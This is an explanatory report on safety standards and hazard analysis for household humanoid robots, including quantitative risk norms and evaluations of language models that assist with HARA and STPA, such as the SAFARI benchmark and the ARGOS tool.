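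A humanoid that balances on two legs can also collapse when it loses power, so cutting the power is no longer a safe way to stop it. ISO is writing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that have to balance actively. According to ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*, ISO approved the project in May 2025, more than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part, and they hope to publish the standard around May 2028. The committee draft, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it does not cover homes. It covers intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, but not dangerous loads such as molten metal or acids.

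ISS's *Robotics — Safety requirements* describes another ISO project, on requirements common to industrial and service robots, which was still a working draft in April 2026. China is moving faster. Sina's *首批人形机器人领域国家标准发布* (2026) reports that China has approved its first six national standards for humanoids. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028* (2026) describes a ministry's draft plan for many more, including some for safety and for grading what a robot can do.

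Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 is due to replace the EU's Machinery Directive in January 2027. Under the new rules, as in ISO 12100, manufacturers start the risk assessment from the limits of the machine, including its intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. If the machine's behaviour is meant to evolve, the assessment must include any hazards from this evolution that are foreseeable at the time of sale. An annex in the 2024 draft of ISO 13482 matches the draft's clauses to the Regulation's requirements.

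The word "foreseeable" makes the law workable for a press or a dishwasher, since manufacturers don't have to analyse uses that no reasonable person would expect. It helps less when a company advertises a robot for whatever its owner needs, because after an accident the company would find it hard to argue that an ordinary household request was unforeseeable.

### Parameters instead of situations

A team that wants to keep the tasks can describe the situations more compactly. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment beyond ISO 26262* (Lurie and Miller, 2018) does this for automated driving, using methods that car engineers already use to manage complexity. One is the equivalence class, a set of cases that should all have the same outcome, so the team needs to analyse only one of them. The resulting HARA was manageable and identified the parameters that matter to safety, their safe boundaries and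 the safety levels that apply.

For the soup robot, the team could replace separate rows for soup, tea and gravy with one parameter, the temperature of an open liquid, and find the threshold above which a spill scalds. A new recipe would then change only the parameter's value.

Under BMW's framework, the team doing the HARA keeps the parameters that affect how bad the outcome would be and leaves out those that only make the fault more likely. Rain can cause a car to brake too late, but it does not change what the collision does to a pedestrian. In the imaginary household table in the previous section, the state of the floor and the light mostly affect whether the robot drops something. Without them, the 120 situations become 20, and the table shrinks from 180,000 rows to 30,000. The engineers still have to deal with wet floors and poor light, but they can do so when they test the design.

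The method depends on knowing which parameters matter. A glass of water and a glass of clear drain cleaner can have the same weight, temperature and shape. If the parameters don't include the contents, both glasses fall into the same class, and handing either to a child counts as the same case. In driving, the objects involved and their speeds account for much of the harm a collision does to people, but nobody has produced a similarly short list of parameters for household tasks in general.

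### Limits that apply to every task

A manufacturer can also build in limits that apply to every task, like the speed limits for the warehouse robots in the previous section. Makers of industrial robots that share a workspace with people already do this. They use the specification ISO/TS 15066, which sets limits on force and pressure for different parts of the human body. According to The Robot Report, the revised standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, now includes the requirements for using robots alongside people. Artificial Corner reports that NEO has a cap on the force of its motors and a software limit on its speed in tight spaces.

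Each limit prevents some injuries, misses others and rules out some useful work:

| Limit | What it prevents | What it misses | What the robot can no longer do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed near people | Hard collisions | Cuts, scalds, falls onto people | Catch a cup that is about to fall |
| Force of the arms | Crushing, heavy blows | Cuts | Open a tight jar, help someone stand up |
| Temperature of objects it picks up | Burns and scalds from the load | Fires from appliances it switches on | Serve soup or tea |
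| Weight of objects it picks up | Injuries from dropped heavy loads | A dropped knife | Carry the shopping |

A limit can also cause an accident. If the force limit is low enough to protect fingers, the robot may let go of a person who is leaning on it.

Speed limits are less effective for a humanoid than for a robot on a wide, stable base. NEO weighs 30 kg and is 168 cm tall. At 1 metre per second, its kinetic energy is ½ × 30 × 1², or 15 joules. If it topples over, the fall releases about 30 × 9.8 × 0.84, or 250 joules, assuming its centre of mass is halfway up. That is roughly 16 times as much. Only part of that energy would reach a person underneath, but walking more slowly hardly reduces the energy of the fall. To reduce the risk, the designers would have to make the robot lighter or shorter, or keep it from falling.

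The largest gap is harm that needs hardly any force, speed or heat. A robot can give somebody the wrong tablets, open the front door for a toddler or turn on the gas without lighting it while moving slowly and gently.

### A budget for injuries

Warg and colleagues replace the list of hazardous events with their quantitative risk norm, the budget of permitted harm from the previous section. They first divide the possible consequences into classes by severity and set a maximum frequency for each class. Their example for automated driving has six classes, three for injuries and three for less serious consequences, such as dented bodywork or forcing someone else to make an emergency manoeuvre.

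The team then sorts everything that could go wrong into incident types. These must be complete and mutually exclusive, so that each incident counts exactly once, and they should be useful to the engineers. Warg and colleagues consider separate types for hitting a pedestrian at 17 km/h and at 19 km/h too fine, but a boundary at 10 km/h makes sense if severe injuries become much more likely above it. A separate type for pedestrians with haemophilia would be pointless, because developers could hardly write a requirement for the car to recognise them.

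Next, the team estimates how the incidents of each type divide among the classes. In the illustration, 70% of collisions with a pedestrian or cyclist below 10 km/h cause light injuries and 30% moderate ones. The norm is met if, for every consequence class j,

f(j,1) + f(j,2) + … + f(j,n) ≤ F(j)

where f(j,k) is how often incidents of type k lead to consequence j, n is the number of incident types, and F(j) is the limit for the class. If the sum for a class is too high, the team has to lower the permitted frequency of at least one type. The permitted frequency of each type then becomes its safety goal.

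Here is how this could work for a million household robots over one year, using invented numbers. An incident that fits two types, such as a robot falling on someone while carrying a pan of soup, counts under the first.

| Incident type | Incidents | Light injuries | Serious injuries | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot hits or falls on someone | 5,000 | 4,849 | 150 | 1 |
| Something hot or sharp that the robot is handling injures someone | 2,000 | 1,599 | 400 | 1 |
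| The robot injures someone in any other way | 500 | 397 | 100 | 3 |
| Total | 7,500 | 6,845 | 650 | 5 |
| Limit | – | 10,000 | 500 | 10 |

Light injuries and deaths are within their limits, but serious injuries exceed theirs by 150. The manufacturer could halve the permitted number of incidents with hot or sharp objects to 1,000. If the same share of them are serious, total serious injuries fall to 450. The safety goal would be that hot or sharp objects handled by the robots injure people no more than 1,000 times a year per million robots. Engineers could choose how to meet this goal, such as by having the robots use closed containers, keep away from children or not carry soup at all.

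The third type keeps the table complete, but an engineer can't work out what to build from "in any other way", and in the example this type accounts for the fewest incidents and the most deaths. The manufacturer could list fires, poisoning and electric shocks as separate types, but some incidents would always fall outside the named types. Warg and colleagues have less of this problem with collisions, but they find it harder to define the incidents that an automated vehicle causes between other road users.

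The totals also don't show who gets hurt. Warg and colleagues say that goals that meet a low limit on deaths would hardly be acceptable if all the victims were children, which could happen if children turned out to be harder to avoid. A household norm would probably need separate limits for children, at least for scalds.

They expect people to dislike the explicit numbers, which in effect set how many people the product may kill and injure. The older method involves similar judgements but does not spell them out. *Risk Management Core* (2023) points out that ISO 26262 never states which risk acceptance criteria the ASILs are based on. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) distinguishes absolute notions of safety, which assume no risk, from relative ones, which include a criterion for acceptable risk. A risk norm makes sense only under a relative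 notion.

### Where the numbers come from

The team no longer has to prove that it has thought of every situation, but it has to know how often things go wrong. Researchers and national accident databases have a lot of data on how injuries from cars depend on speed. For household robots, the nearest equivalent might be hospital figures on scalds, but those describe people handling hot liquids themselves. The frequencies could also change quickly. If a popular video showed a robot trimming a hedge, more owners might ask their robots to do it, and injuries from sharp objects could rise within a week without any change to the robot.

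Direct testing is practical only for common injuries. To show with 95% confidence that a rate is below some limit, a manufacturer must operate its robots without an event for about three times the average interval between events at that limit. The invented limit of 500 serious injuries per million robots a year would require 6,000 robot-years without a serious injury. The limit of ten deaths per million robots a year would require 300,000 robot-years without a death. All the full-size humanoids sold worldwide in 2025 would have to work for 43 years to accumulate that much operation. BMW's framework calls the same problem in cars the "approval trap".

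He and colleagues also want developers to prove that the remaining risk is below a threshold, rather than that the machine is safe in every scenario. For large-scale use, they cite thresholds of one failure per billion flight hours for aircraft and one per 10,000 items for robots that handle objects. The second threshold would be lenient for a home robot. At that rate, a robot that handles 50 items a day would fail almost twice a year, and a million of them would fail about 1.8 million times a year. The invented budget allows 6,500 incidents after the correction, so no more than about one in 280 of those failures could injure anyone.

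He and colleagues see simulation as a partial answer, because developers can run far more tests in a simulator than in real homes. But a simulator can underestimate the risk if its model of the machine or its surroundings is wrong. They suggest assuming reasonable worst cases for how people interact with the machine, such as someone trying to defeat the safety measures.

BMW avoids much of the testing by breaking the risk down. For a sudden event, the framework multiplies four numbers: how often the scenario occurs, how likely the system is to react wrongly, how likely a wrong reaction is to cause a collision, and how likely the collision is to cause an injury. In one example with illustrative numbers, a car has stopped partly in the lane. The scenario occurs once every 50 hours, a vehicle that fails to react always collides, and one collision in ten is fatal. If the vehicle never reacted,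 there would be one death every 500 hours. If the team allows this scenario one death per billion hours, the system can fail to react in at most one of every two million encounters.

Testing the whole system to that level would take about two million encounters without a failure, or 100 million hours of driving. BMW therefore uses three kinds of sensor (camera, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light) and brakes if at least two of them detect the obstacle. In another example, three sensors each encounter 1,000 pedestrians. The first detects them all, the second misses one and the third misses two. The framework's cautious estimates of their failure rates are 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002, which puts the chance that at least two fail together at about 11 in a million. Reaching the same estimate by testing the combined system would take about 100,000 successful stops.

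This calculation assumes that the sensors fail independently. A household robot could use the same approach to detect a child. Three sensors would not help, however, if the planner identified the child and the tablets correctly but lacked the information that the tablets are dangerous. Running three language models and taking a vote would help only to the extent that the models have different gaps in knowledge.

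BMW also still lists its scenarios. Under its framework, engineers look for every combination of traffic scenario and vehicle behaviour that could cause harm, but they know of no method guaranteed to find them all, even for a traffic-jam system. They use numbers to decide what to do about each scenario and whether the total risk is acceptable. For software errors, they follow the development methods that ISO 26262 prescribes, since there is no widely accepted way to measure software reliability statistically. This is the best-documented industrial use of quantitative criteria, and BMW still keeps the list, which it makes manageable by restricting the product.

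Other researchers have used the risk norm more directly. *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) divides the permitted accident rate by the rate at which the vehicle meets pedestrians, separately for different types of road. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the norm allows one collision in ten million hours. In a city where the vehicle meets a pedestrian every hour, it is allowed to hit one in every ten million pedestrians it meets. On a motorway where it meets one every 1,000 hours, it is allowed to hit one in every 10,000. The calculation needs reliable exposure figures, and *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) cautions that exposure depends on the automated system. An earlier case study had estimated exposure from human drivers on a prescribed route.

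Gyllenhammar, de Campos and colleagues (2026) build this dependence into the vehicle's decisions in *A Framework for Precautionary Safety for Automated Driving Systems*. Their framework restricts how the vehicle may drive to meet target rates for accidents, injuries and deaths, and adjusts the restrictions to the conditions and to what the vehicle can currently do. They tried it in a simulation where a pedestrian might step into the road while another car follows close behind, so that braking protects one person and endangers another. The soup robot faces a similar choice when a child runs into its path, and engineers could measure how much soup spills at each level of braking. For the tablets, they would need to know how often a robot told to "give Grandma her pills" finds somebody else's pills on the table.

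## Automating the analysis when the functions are known

A manufacturer that limits its robot to a fixed set of tasks can automate part of the HARA. Engineers did this with ordinary databases years before language models were good enough to help. The database that Bagschik and colleagues built for the hard-shoulder vehicle could use rules to remove events that made no sense, such as a failure to recognise an object on an empty hard shoulder. It could not identify which of the remaining events would hurt someone, so experts still had to judge them.

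Other researchers use ontologies, which are formal vocabularies of the things that can occur in a setting and how they can relate. An ontology for a motorway might include the statements that a slip road joins the right-hand lane and that a broken-down car can stand on the hard shoulder. Software can then use them to build plausible scenes, instead of building every combination and discarding most of them. Wu and colleagues credit this work with making hazardous events easier to derive and trace, but point out that experts still have to choose the ratings. Experts also have to write the ontology, which for a kitchen would mean entering that soup is a liquid, that liquids spill and that toddlers sit on floors.

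Automating STPA used to require similar effort. *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (Diemert and Weber, 2023) describes earlier methods in which an algorithm searches a formal model of the system for unsafe actions, and notes that skilled analysts have to build the model first. A language model can work from a description in ordinary prose, and its training text already covers everyday things such as soup, floors and toddlers.

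### Seventy-eight questions about a water heater

Diemert and Weber tested whether ChatGPT could help an analyst with STPA. They chose a water heater because its parts have everyday names. In the simplest version, a controller switches on a heating element, and a thermometer reports the water temperature. The dangerous event was water leaving the tank at more than 90°C. They combined each command with STPA's standard phrases and asked ChatGPT, for example, whether switching on the heater too early could cause that event. They then added valves and a second feedback loop to make the system more complex.

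They sorted every word of the answers into one of three groups: correct and useful, correct but not useful, or incorrect.

| Version of the heater | Questions | Answers with something useful | Share of words that were incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest | 6 | 5 | 11% |
| Medium | 28 | 20 | 17% |
| Most complex | 44 | 25 | 36% |

Of the 78 answers, 50 contained something useful and 46 contained an error, so at least 18 contained both. One of ChatGPT's answers contained the correct claim that opening the inflow valve too early would not overheat the water, but also the false claim that the valve does not affect the temperature. The incoming water cools the tank. An analyst who copied this answer into a worksheet would have the right entry with a false explanation, and might rely on that explanation when assessing the next valve.

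Diemert and Weber thought their scores understated the benefit, because even wrong explanations made them think again about the system. The rising share of errors is still worrying, because analysts need help mainly with complicated systems, and even the most complex heater was far simpler than a car.

The researchers had also told ChatGPT that there were no other dangerous events. In trial runs without that sentence, it described others, such as the water freezing. These extra events were a nuisance in a controlled experiment, but they are close to what a HARA team wants from brainstorming.

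Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, varied how much experts took part in the analysis. They had ChatGPT look for unsafe control actions in an automatic emergency brake and in a system that manages electricity demand, and compared the results with lists other experts had published. When they asked for the whole STPA at once, ChatGPT found some new unsafe actions but missed some on the published lists. When they went through the method step by step, it found everything on the lists and more. The results were best when experts analysed each answer before asking the next question.

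Qi and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT, used carefully, may outperform human experts, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests. The published analysis lists only four unsafe actions for the brake command, and one is braking for too long or too short a time. The best sessions also combined ChatGPT with a new team of experts, and no team reanalyzed the same systems without ChatGPT for comparison.

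Qi and colleagues did not find that complexity made the answers worse. According to their 95% confidence interval, the share of correct unsafe actions fell by at most about eight percentage points between the simplest and the most complex diagrams. In the water heater experiment, the share of incorrect words rose by 25 points. The two teams studied different systems and measured different things, so both may be right.

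The wording of the prompt made more difference. A prompt that spelled out the elements of an unsafe control action raised the share of correct answers by about nine percentage points compared with a plain question. But it produced on average 1.5 fewer correct answers per command than a general prompt that told ChatGPT to act as a safety expert. A team that wants to miss as few unsafe control actions as possible might reasonably choose the general prompt and accept having to delete more wrong answers.

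### From an item definition to safety goals in a day

In *Engineering Safety Requirements for Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models*, Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2024), from Volvo Cars, the driving-software company Zenseact and two universities in Gothenburg, tried to automate the whole sequence. They first asked ChatGPT for a HARA of two functions without describing either. The hazards were sensible for automatic emergency braking, which many public documents cover, but wrong for a newer function that steers around an obstacle. A test on emergency braking, such as the one by Qi and colleagues, may therefore measure how well a model remembers published material.

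Nouri and colleagues used the steering function for the rest of this stage and split the HARA into small steps, each with its own prompt. GPT-4 proposed malfunctions and scenarios, described the hazardous events, rated their severity and wrote the safety goals. An ordinary program combined the malfunctions with the scenarios and asked GPT-4 for a safety goal for every event rated above S0, because these steps must be complete but don't require imagination. The run took less than a day, not counting review.

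Nine safety experts from three companies then reviewed 20 of the hazardous events without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They made 71 comments, some about plain errors. In one row, the scenario had a truck approaching from the left, but the reason for the severity rating described a large stationary object. In another, the model chose S2 although nothing in the function limited the car's speed, which could have been 130 km/h. One reviewer asked whether the analysis covered sharp turns, where unwanted steering could make the car unstable. Others found safety goals that repeated one another in different words, because GPT-4 had written each in a separate conversation.

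The nine reviewers made 71 comments, about eight each. This might be normal for a first draft, but it is impossible to tell because the reviewers did not also get a human-written HARA of the same function. Their marks for completeness are also hard to interpret, because GPT-4 had selected the sample they saw. One expert gave the lowest mark for completeness, saying that it was difficult to see a systematic approach behind the scenarios. After learning how the team had produced them, the expert conceded that nobody has a systematic method yet and that finding scenarios is more like a craft.

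Another reviewer objected that the scenarios were too detailed and could make exposure look lower than it is. Nouri and colleagues had asked for this detail because, if a scenario omits the speed, the model's severity rating depends on an assumed speed that a reviewer may never see. They suggest grouping the detailed scenarios under broader ones so that a team can rate exposure for the whole group.

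The next version used a car company's private copy of GPT-4, its internal instructions for HARA and one of its unpublished functions. The company's instructions were much more detailed than the standard and improved the output significantly. The tool also suggested four kinds of safety goal for each event: prevent the failure, keep the vehicle out of the situation, make the harm easier to avoid, or make it less severe. For a robot that could spill soup on a child, these goals might be to limit how hard the robot brakes, wait until the child has left the kitchen, sound a warning, and put a lid on the soup.

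Four engineers from the team responsible for the function tried this version in separate sessions of one to two hours. They supplied the failure modes and scenarios themselves, so the sessions tested only the later steps. They found the goals generally well structured, but some did not fully cover the hazardous event and others were irrelevant. One engineer preferred too many suggestions to too few, because a person can delete an irrelevant goal but may not notice a missing one. Nouri and colleagues agreed and left the filtering to people, so the tool speeds up the writing but someone still has to spend time reviewing the results.

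### Teams of models and tools that wait for approval

*Aegis* (Shi, Qi and colleagues, 2024) divides the work among several roles, all played by Alibaba's Qwen-Max model. A "manager" does the HARA and writes requirements, an "expert" criticises and revises them, and a test engineer plans the tests. The most advanced version can also search a library of documents, including VDA 702, the German catalogue of driving situations. Human safety managers and OpenAI's GPT-4o both scored this version's results above those of simpler versions and of GPT-4o working alone.

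The ranking is weak evidence about hazard analysis because the scores are for the requirements and test cases, and the function was again emergency braking. Shi and colleagues had also revised the prompts in response to comments from safety managers, so the winning version was already partly tuned to its graders' preferences.

Several other groups have let a model do the analysis unaided. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, found weaknesses in the analyses by both ChatGPT and Gemini, though ChatGPT generally did better. *Towards LLM-augmented Situation Space Analysis for the Hazard and Risk Assessment* (2024) concludes that the output is not yet reliable enough for safety documents. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026) calls for better prompts, models trained for the field and stronger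 reasoning. Wu and colleagues also cite Kranz and colleagues (2024), who built a GPT-4 assistant for HAZOP studies of people working with robots, and describe research in this area as mostly studies of single cases or systems.

Developers have responded by requiring an engineer to approve the work at set points. The HARA assistant in Fraunhofer IKS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to Reliable Hazard Identification* first turns a short description of the system into a list of what the system should do. The engineer corrects this list before the tool suggests any hazards, then removes duplicates and irrelevant entries before it suggests ratings. Correcting the list first keeps an error in the description from spreading to every later row. The tool therefore needs a description that an engineer can check in advance. Unlike a maker of soup-carrying robots, a maker of general-purpose robots cannot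 provide one.

*Multi-Agent LLM Architecture for Systems Engineering Automation* describes a system that likewise lets engineers approve, reject or change intermediate results. Its abstract reports that initial evaluations point to a significant reduction in engineering effort, but gives no figure. Fraunhofer IKS also gives no figures for time saved or hazards missed, so the case for these tools depends more on their design than on results.

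### Rating machines whose answers are already known

Ratings are easier to test for machinery, because published reference answers exist. In *Clever Hans in the Loop?*, Iyenghar (2025) tested the free version of ChatGPT on a motorised gate, an autonomous transport vehicle, a weaving machine and a printing press, using the required performance levels in a report by the German occupational safety institute IFA as the reference. ChatGPT's results agreed with the report for all four machines after experts had reviewed its answers and asked follow-up questions.

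The experts had the right answers and kept prompting ChatGPT until it gave them, so the experiment has the same weakness as the case of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but took its cues from the people watching. For the danger of the gate crushing someone, ChatGPT first chose level d, while the report has c. The experts asked it to reassess the risk with a pressure-sensitive edge fitted, and it changed its answer to c. But the required level is a measure of how reliable the edge must be, so fitting the edge is no reason to lower it.

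The questions also revealed the hazards to ChatGPT. The first prompt for the weaving machine included an instruction to focus on crushing between two named parts during an unexpected restart, which is exactly the hazard in the report. Iyenghar estimates that the gate analysis took half an hour instead of an hour. This may be a fair estimate of the time saved on typing up an analysis whose content the engineer already knows.

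*Empirical Evaluation of Reasoning LLMs in Machinery Functional Safety Risk Assessment* (2025) is a stricter test that compares six models that can reason before answering, including versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT-5, and six ways of prompting them. One set of hazards is worded in the style of the standard, and another is described in engineers' own words. When the prompt contained the rules for choosing a level, the models made almost no mistakes on the standard wording and remained reliable on the engineers' descriptions. When the prompt asked them to reason step by step without the rules, the results varied, the levels were often too high, and the answers took two to ten times as long.

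The near-perfect scores are for a narrow task, because the hazard descriptions contain or imply the answers to the risk graph's three questions. Once a model has picked out those answers, a few lines of ordinary code can find the level without error. The hard part of a HARA is deciding what the answers are.

### Nine models and 3,000 industrial cases

Wu and colleagues built the SAFARI benchmark, a fixed set of cases with reference answers, to test this kind of judgement. They tested nine models on 1,000 of their 3,000 cases and took worked examples from another 1,600. Each case gives eleven facts, including the malfunction, the manoeuvre, the road, the weather, the speeds and the position of other road users. The malfunction is always unrequested drive force. Because the cases supply both the fault and the situation, a high score would not show that a model can find hazards a team has overlooked.

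The benchmark has two tasks. In the hazard analysis, the model describes the hazardous event, the hazard and the people at risk. In the risk assessment, it rates exposure, severity and controllability, writes a safety goal, and estimates how long the car can tolerate the fault before someone could be hurt. A program works out the ASIL from the three ratings. Every prompt included three solved cases. In half the runs, the model also had to write out its reasoning before answering.

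Another language model, Qwen3.6-Max, compared the written answers with the engineers' versions and marked them from 1 to 5. Wu and colleagues converted the marks to a scale from 0 to 1. When they answered directly, all nine models scored at least 0.956 for identifying the people at risk. This is the easiest part, since the case already includes whether the other road user is a pedestrian or a car. The best score for the causal chain from the malfunction to the accident was 0.200, or 1.8 on the original scale.

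Wu and colleagues blame missing context. In their example, the engineers described a car that unexpectedly produces drive force on a downhill urban road and hits a vehicle 33 metres ahead. The model's version was a car that accelerates on a straight urban road and hits the vehicle ahead. It omitted the slope and distance, which both affect whether the driver can stop.

However, the score of 0.200 may exaggerate the problem. The published summary of this case does not mention a slope, so the model may not have known about it. The small GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.197, almost the same as the much larger GPT-5.5, which suggests that something other than the models' ability kept the scores down. The marker could also be too strict. Wu and colleagues compared its marks with those of certified engineers on 180 answers and found correlations of about 0.8 to 0.95. The marker and the engineers therefore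 mostly ranked the answers in the same order, but the marker could still have given lower marks overall.

### Worse than a few simple rules

The ratings do not depend on a marker, because each one is either the engineers' choice or not. Wu and colleagues score them mainly with a measure called macro-F1, which prevents a model from doing well just by choosing the most common class. For each class, precision is the share of the model's answers in that class that are right, and recall is the share of the cases in that class that the model finds. F1 combines them:

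F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over the classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones. Suppose 60 of 100 events are QM, 25 are A, 10 are B and 5 are C. A program that always answers QM is right 60% of the time. Its F1 is 0.75 for QM and 0 for the other three, so its macro-F1 is only 0.19.

With nine models and two ways of prompting, there were 18 runs. Wu and colleagues compared them with a handful of fixed rules:

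| Rating | Best model run | Simple rules | Model runs that scored below the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.318 | 0.113 | 0 of 18 |
| Severity | 0.514 | 0.444 | 12 of 18 |
| Controllability | 0.216 | 0.145 | 13 of 18 |
| ASIL | 0.261 | 0.171 | 5 of 18 |

The rules are crude. The controllability rule gives C2 if the car has no driver or the other road user is too close, and C0 otherwise. Although it can never produce C1 or C3, it outperformed most of the models.

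GPT-5.5 had the best macro-F1 for the ASIL, 0.261, and gave the right level in 41.5% of cases. The scores for safety goals tracked the share of correct ASILs almost exactly, although every case involved the same malfunction. This is probably because an event rated QM does not need a safety goal, so a model that got the level wrong often wrote an unnecessary goal or omitted a required one.

The most dangerous error was rating an event as QM when the engineers had given it an ASIL, because the developers would then have no safety goal for it, and a reviewer who checked only the rows with an ASIL would not see it. The models made this error much more often when they reasoned in writing. They rated 14.9% of the events that the engineers had given ASIL A, B or C as QM when they answered directly, and 41.0% when they wrote out their reasoning. For ASIL C, the strictest level in the collection,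 the figure rose from 10.8% to 39.2%.

A company choosing a tool could easily miss this, because at least six of the nine models gave the right ASIL more often when they reasoned in writing. One version of Qwen3.5 improved from 24% to 53%, the highest score. Accuracy probably rose because QM is so common in the collection that a model can gain more correct answers by choosing it too often than it loses on the serious cases. On average, written reasoning did help models estimate how long the car could tolerate the fault, which is closer to a calculation.

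### A pedestrian 33 metres ahead

Controllability was the hardest rating for the models. In one example from Wu and colleagues, a car slowing down for a junction at 40 km/h produces unrequested drive force while a pedestrian or cyclist is crossing 33 metres ahead. The engineers rated the event E4, S3 and C1, which add up to 8 and give ASIL B. A model chose C3, which raised the sum to 10 and the result to ASIL D, a level that no case in the collection has.

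At 40 km/h, the car covers 11.1 metres a second. Suppose the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s², the values the aFAS team used. Without the fault, the car would travel 16.7 metres before braking and 10.3 metres while braking, and would stop six metres short of the pedestrian. With the fault, it speeds up until the driver brakes. If it accelerates at 1 m/s², it stops after 31 metres, about two metres short of the pedestrian. At 2 m/s², it needs 35.5 metres to stop and hits the pedestrian.

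The driver is already slowing down and probably has a foot on or near the brake. With a reaction time of one second, even the car that accelerates at 2 m/s² stops in about 26 metres. C1 means at least 99% of people can usually avoid the harm, which is plausible for alert drivers and a weak fault. An engineer who expected a stronger fault or slower drivers could argue for C2, which would give ASIL C. C3 is harder to defend because it means more than one driver in ten would fail to avoid the harm.

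Wu and colleagues believe that the model focused on how bad the collision would be and did not account for the distance. If so, it counted the same danger twice, since the event already had the highest severity rating. If 33 metres counts as a safe distance here, as it does in the downhill example at the same speed, the simple rules make the opposite mistake and choose C0, so the event becomes QM. Macro-F1 counts both errors equally, although the model's would make the car more expensive to develop and the rules' would leave the pedestrian without a safety goal. It would also count C2 as equally wrong.

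It also treats the engineers' ratings as correct, although separate groups of experts can disagree widely, as they did in the pod workshop. Wu and colleagues had reviewers check the existing ratings, but did not have a new team of engineers rate the 1,000 test cases from scratch. Such a team would score less than 1, and without its score nobody can tell how far 0.261 is below human performance.

The prompts may also have put the models at a disadvantage, because a model given three solved cases has to infer the conventions the engineers followed, such as how much braking they expect from an ordinary driver. Nouri and colleagues got better results by including a company's detailed instructions, and the machinery models became reliable when the prompt contained the rules. A company could include its own controllability guidelines in the prompt and use a program rather than the model to calculate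 stopping distances.

None of the nine models is from Anthropic, and developers have released stronger models since the test. These may do considerably better, especially at working out whether a car can stop in time. Exposure would be harder to improve on, because a model cannot determine by reasoning how often drivers meet a particular situation if the figures are in neither its prompt nor its training data.

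## Generating hazards from open-ended instructions

The tools in the previous section need someone to first describe a known function or fault. ARGOS, which Chen and colleagues published in February 2026, derives functional safety requirements from open-ended instructions such as "deliver hot soup while a child is playing". They believe it is the first automated tool to do this directly, and they present it as an answer to the scaling problem of HARA.

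ARGOS replaces the list of functions with a list of physical attributes. An engineer can write down once how tall children are and how fast they move, then reuse that entry for every errand during which a child might be nearby, even though nobody could list all of those errands.

### From a sentence to a scald

An ordinary grammar parser picks out the units of the sentence, here "child" and "delivery". An embedding model turns each unit into a list of numbers, so that phrases with similar meanings get similar numbers. The software compares these with the entries in a rule base written by experts and adds every entry with a similarity above 0.7 to the prompt. "Kid" should therefore match the entry for "child".

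One entry defines a child as a person between 80 and 120 cm tall, with hands less than 6 cm wide, who can accelerate sideways at more than 2 m/s² within 0.3 seconds. At that rate, a child a metre to the side of the robot's path could be in front of the robot in about a second. A delivery requires the gripper to move to a place the recipient can reach and let go just as the recipient takes hold. Other entries define a drowsy person partly by a grip of less than 10 newtons, and a wet floor by a coefficient of friction below 0.3.

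A language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, then writes hazard scenarios for single factors, pairs and triples. Under the prompt for pairs, the model must describe an accident that could not happen without both factors, and it must not add any object, event or condition that the sentence does not mention. From "child" and "delivery", the model derived the accident in which an emergency stop spills the soup on the child. It needed only these two factors because it added the braking itself.

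ARGOS combines only the entries that match the sentence, which limits the number of scenarios. Three matching entries allow seven combinations: three single factors, three pairs and one triple. In the tests, 48 sentences produced 365 scenarios, an average of 7.6 each.

### From the scald to a braking limit

For each scenario, ARGOS retrieves passages from safety standards such as ISO 13482 whose wording resembles the hazard, and adds the robot's specification to the prompt. The robot in the tests has a head camera that cannot detect objects closer than 20 cm, a thermal sensor that works from 10 cm to 1.2 metres, and a fast control loop that reacts within a millisecond but cannot predict anything. ARGOS also prompts the model to check whether the usual remedy would cause a new problem. Here the usual remedy, an emergency stop, would cause one, so the resulting requirement limits the robot's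 deceleration to a safe value when it is carrying something hot and might collide with someone, "prioritizing controlled braking over instantaneous stopping".

The model has found a real conflict, but it gives the safe value only as a symbol, A_safe. Chen and colleagues treat this value as part of the robot's specification, but their published specification gives no figure for deceleration. No single figure would be right anyway, because the safe deceleration depends on the bowl.

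While a robot brakes at a steady rate a, the surface of the soup it carries tilts with a slope of a/g, where g is 9.8 m/s². In a bowl 16 cm across, filled to 2 cm below the rim, the soup reaches the rim when a × 8/9.8 = 2, which is at about 2.5 m/s². If the robot brakes suddenly, the soup swings up to roughly twice that height, so the limit is about 1.2 m/s². At that limit, a robot moving at 1 m/s needs 42 cm to stop, compared with 10 cm if it brakes at 5 m/s². With the gentler braking, a child standing 30 cm away would avoid the spill but be hit by the robot. To prevent both, the robot also has to move more slowly. At 0.5 m/s, it can brake gently and still stop within about 10 cm.

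Chen and colleagues deliberately stop at functional requirements because language models tend to make up numbers when they write technical ones. They regard the remaining work as straightforward engineering, but in this case it includes setting the speed limit, without which the requirement could cause a collision.

The force limit that ARGOS wrote for the rose and the balloon also needs an engineer's attention, because a thorn can pierce a balloon with very little force. Keeping the two apart would be more reliable. *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* (2026) describes a system that produces spatial limits like this from a task and an image. Its model chooses from a fixed set of functions, such as "avoid above", and fills in the objects, for example to keep the robot from carrying a cup over a laptop.

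### How the scenarios scored

Chen and colleagues compared ARGOS with two simpler ways of prompting the same model. The plain prompt contained only the sentence and the robot's specification. The step-by-step prompt also told the model to identify what was vulnerable, simulate the robot's movements one at a time and predict the consequences. Another model, Gemini-3-Pro, scored the scenarios from 1 to 10 on how physically plausible they were, how rare or hidden the risk was, and how useful they were for writing requirements. ARGOS scored highest on all three, whether DeepSeek or GPT-4o generated the scenarios.

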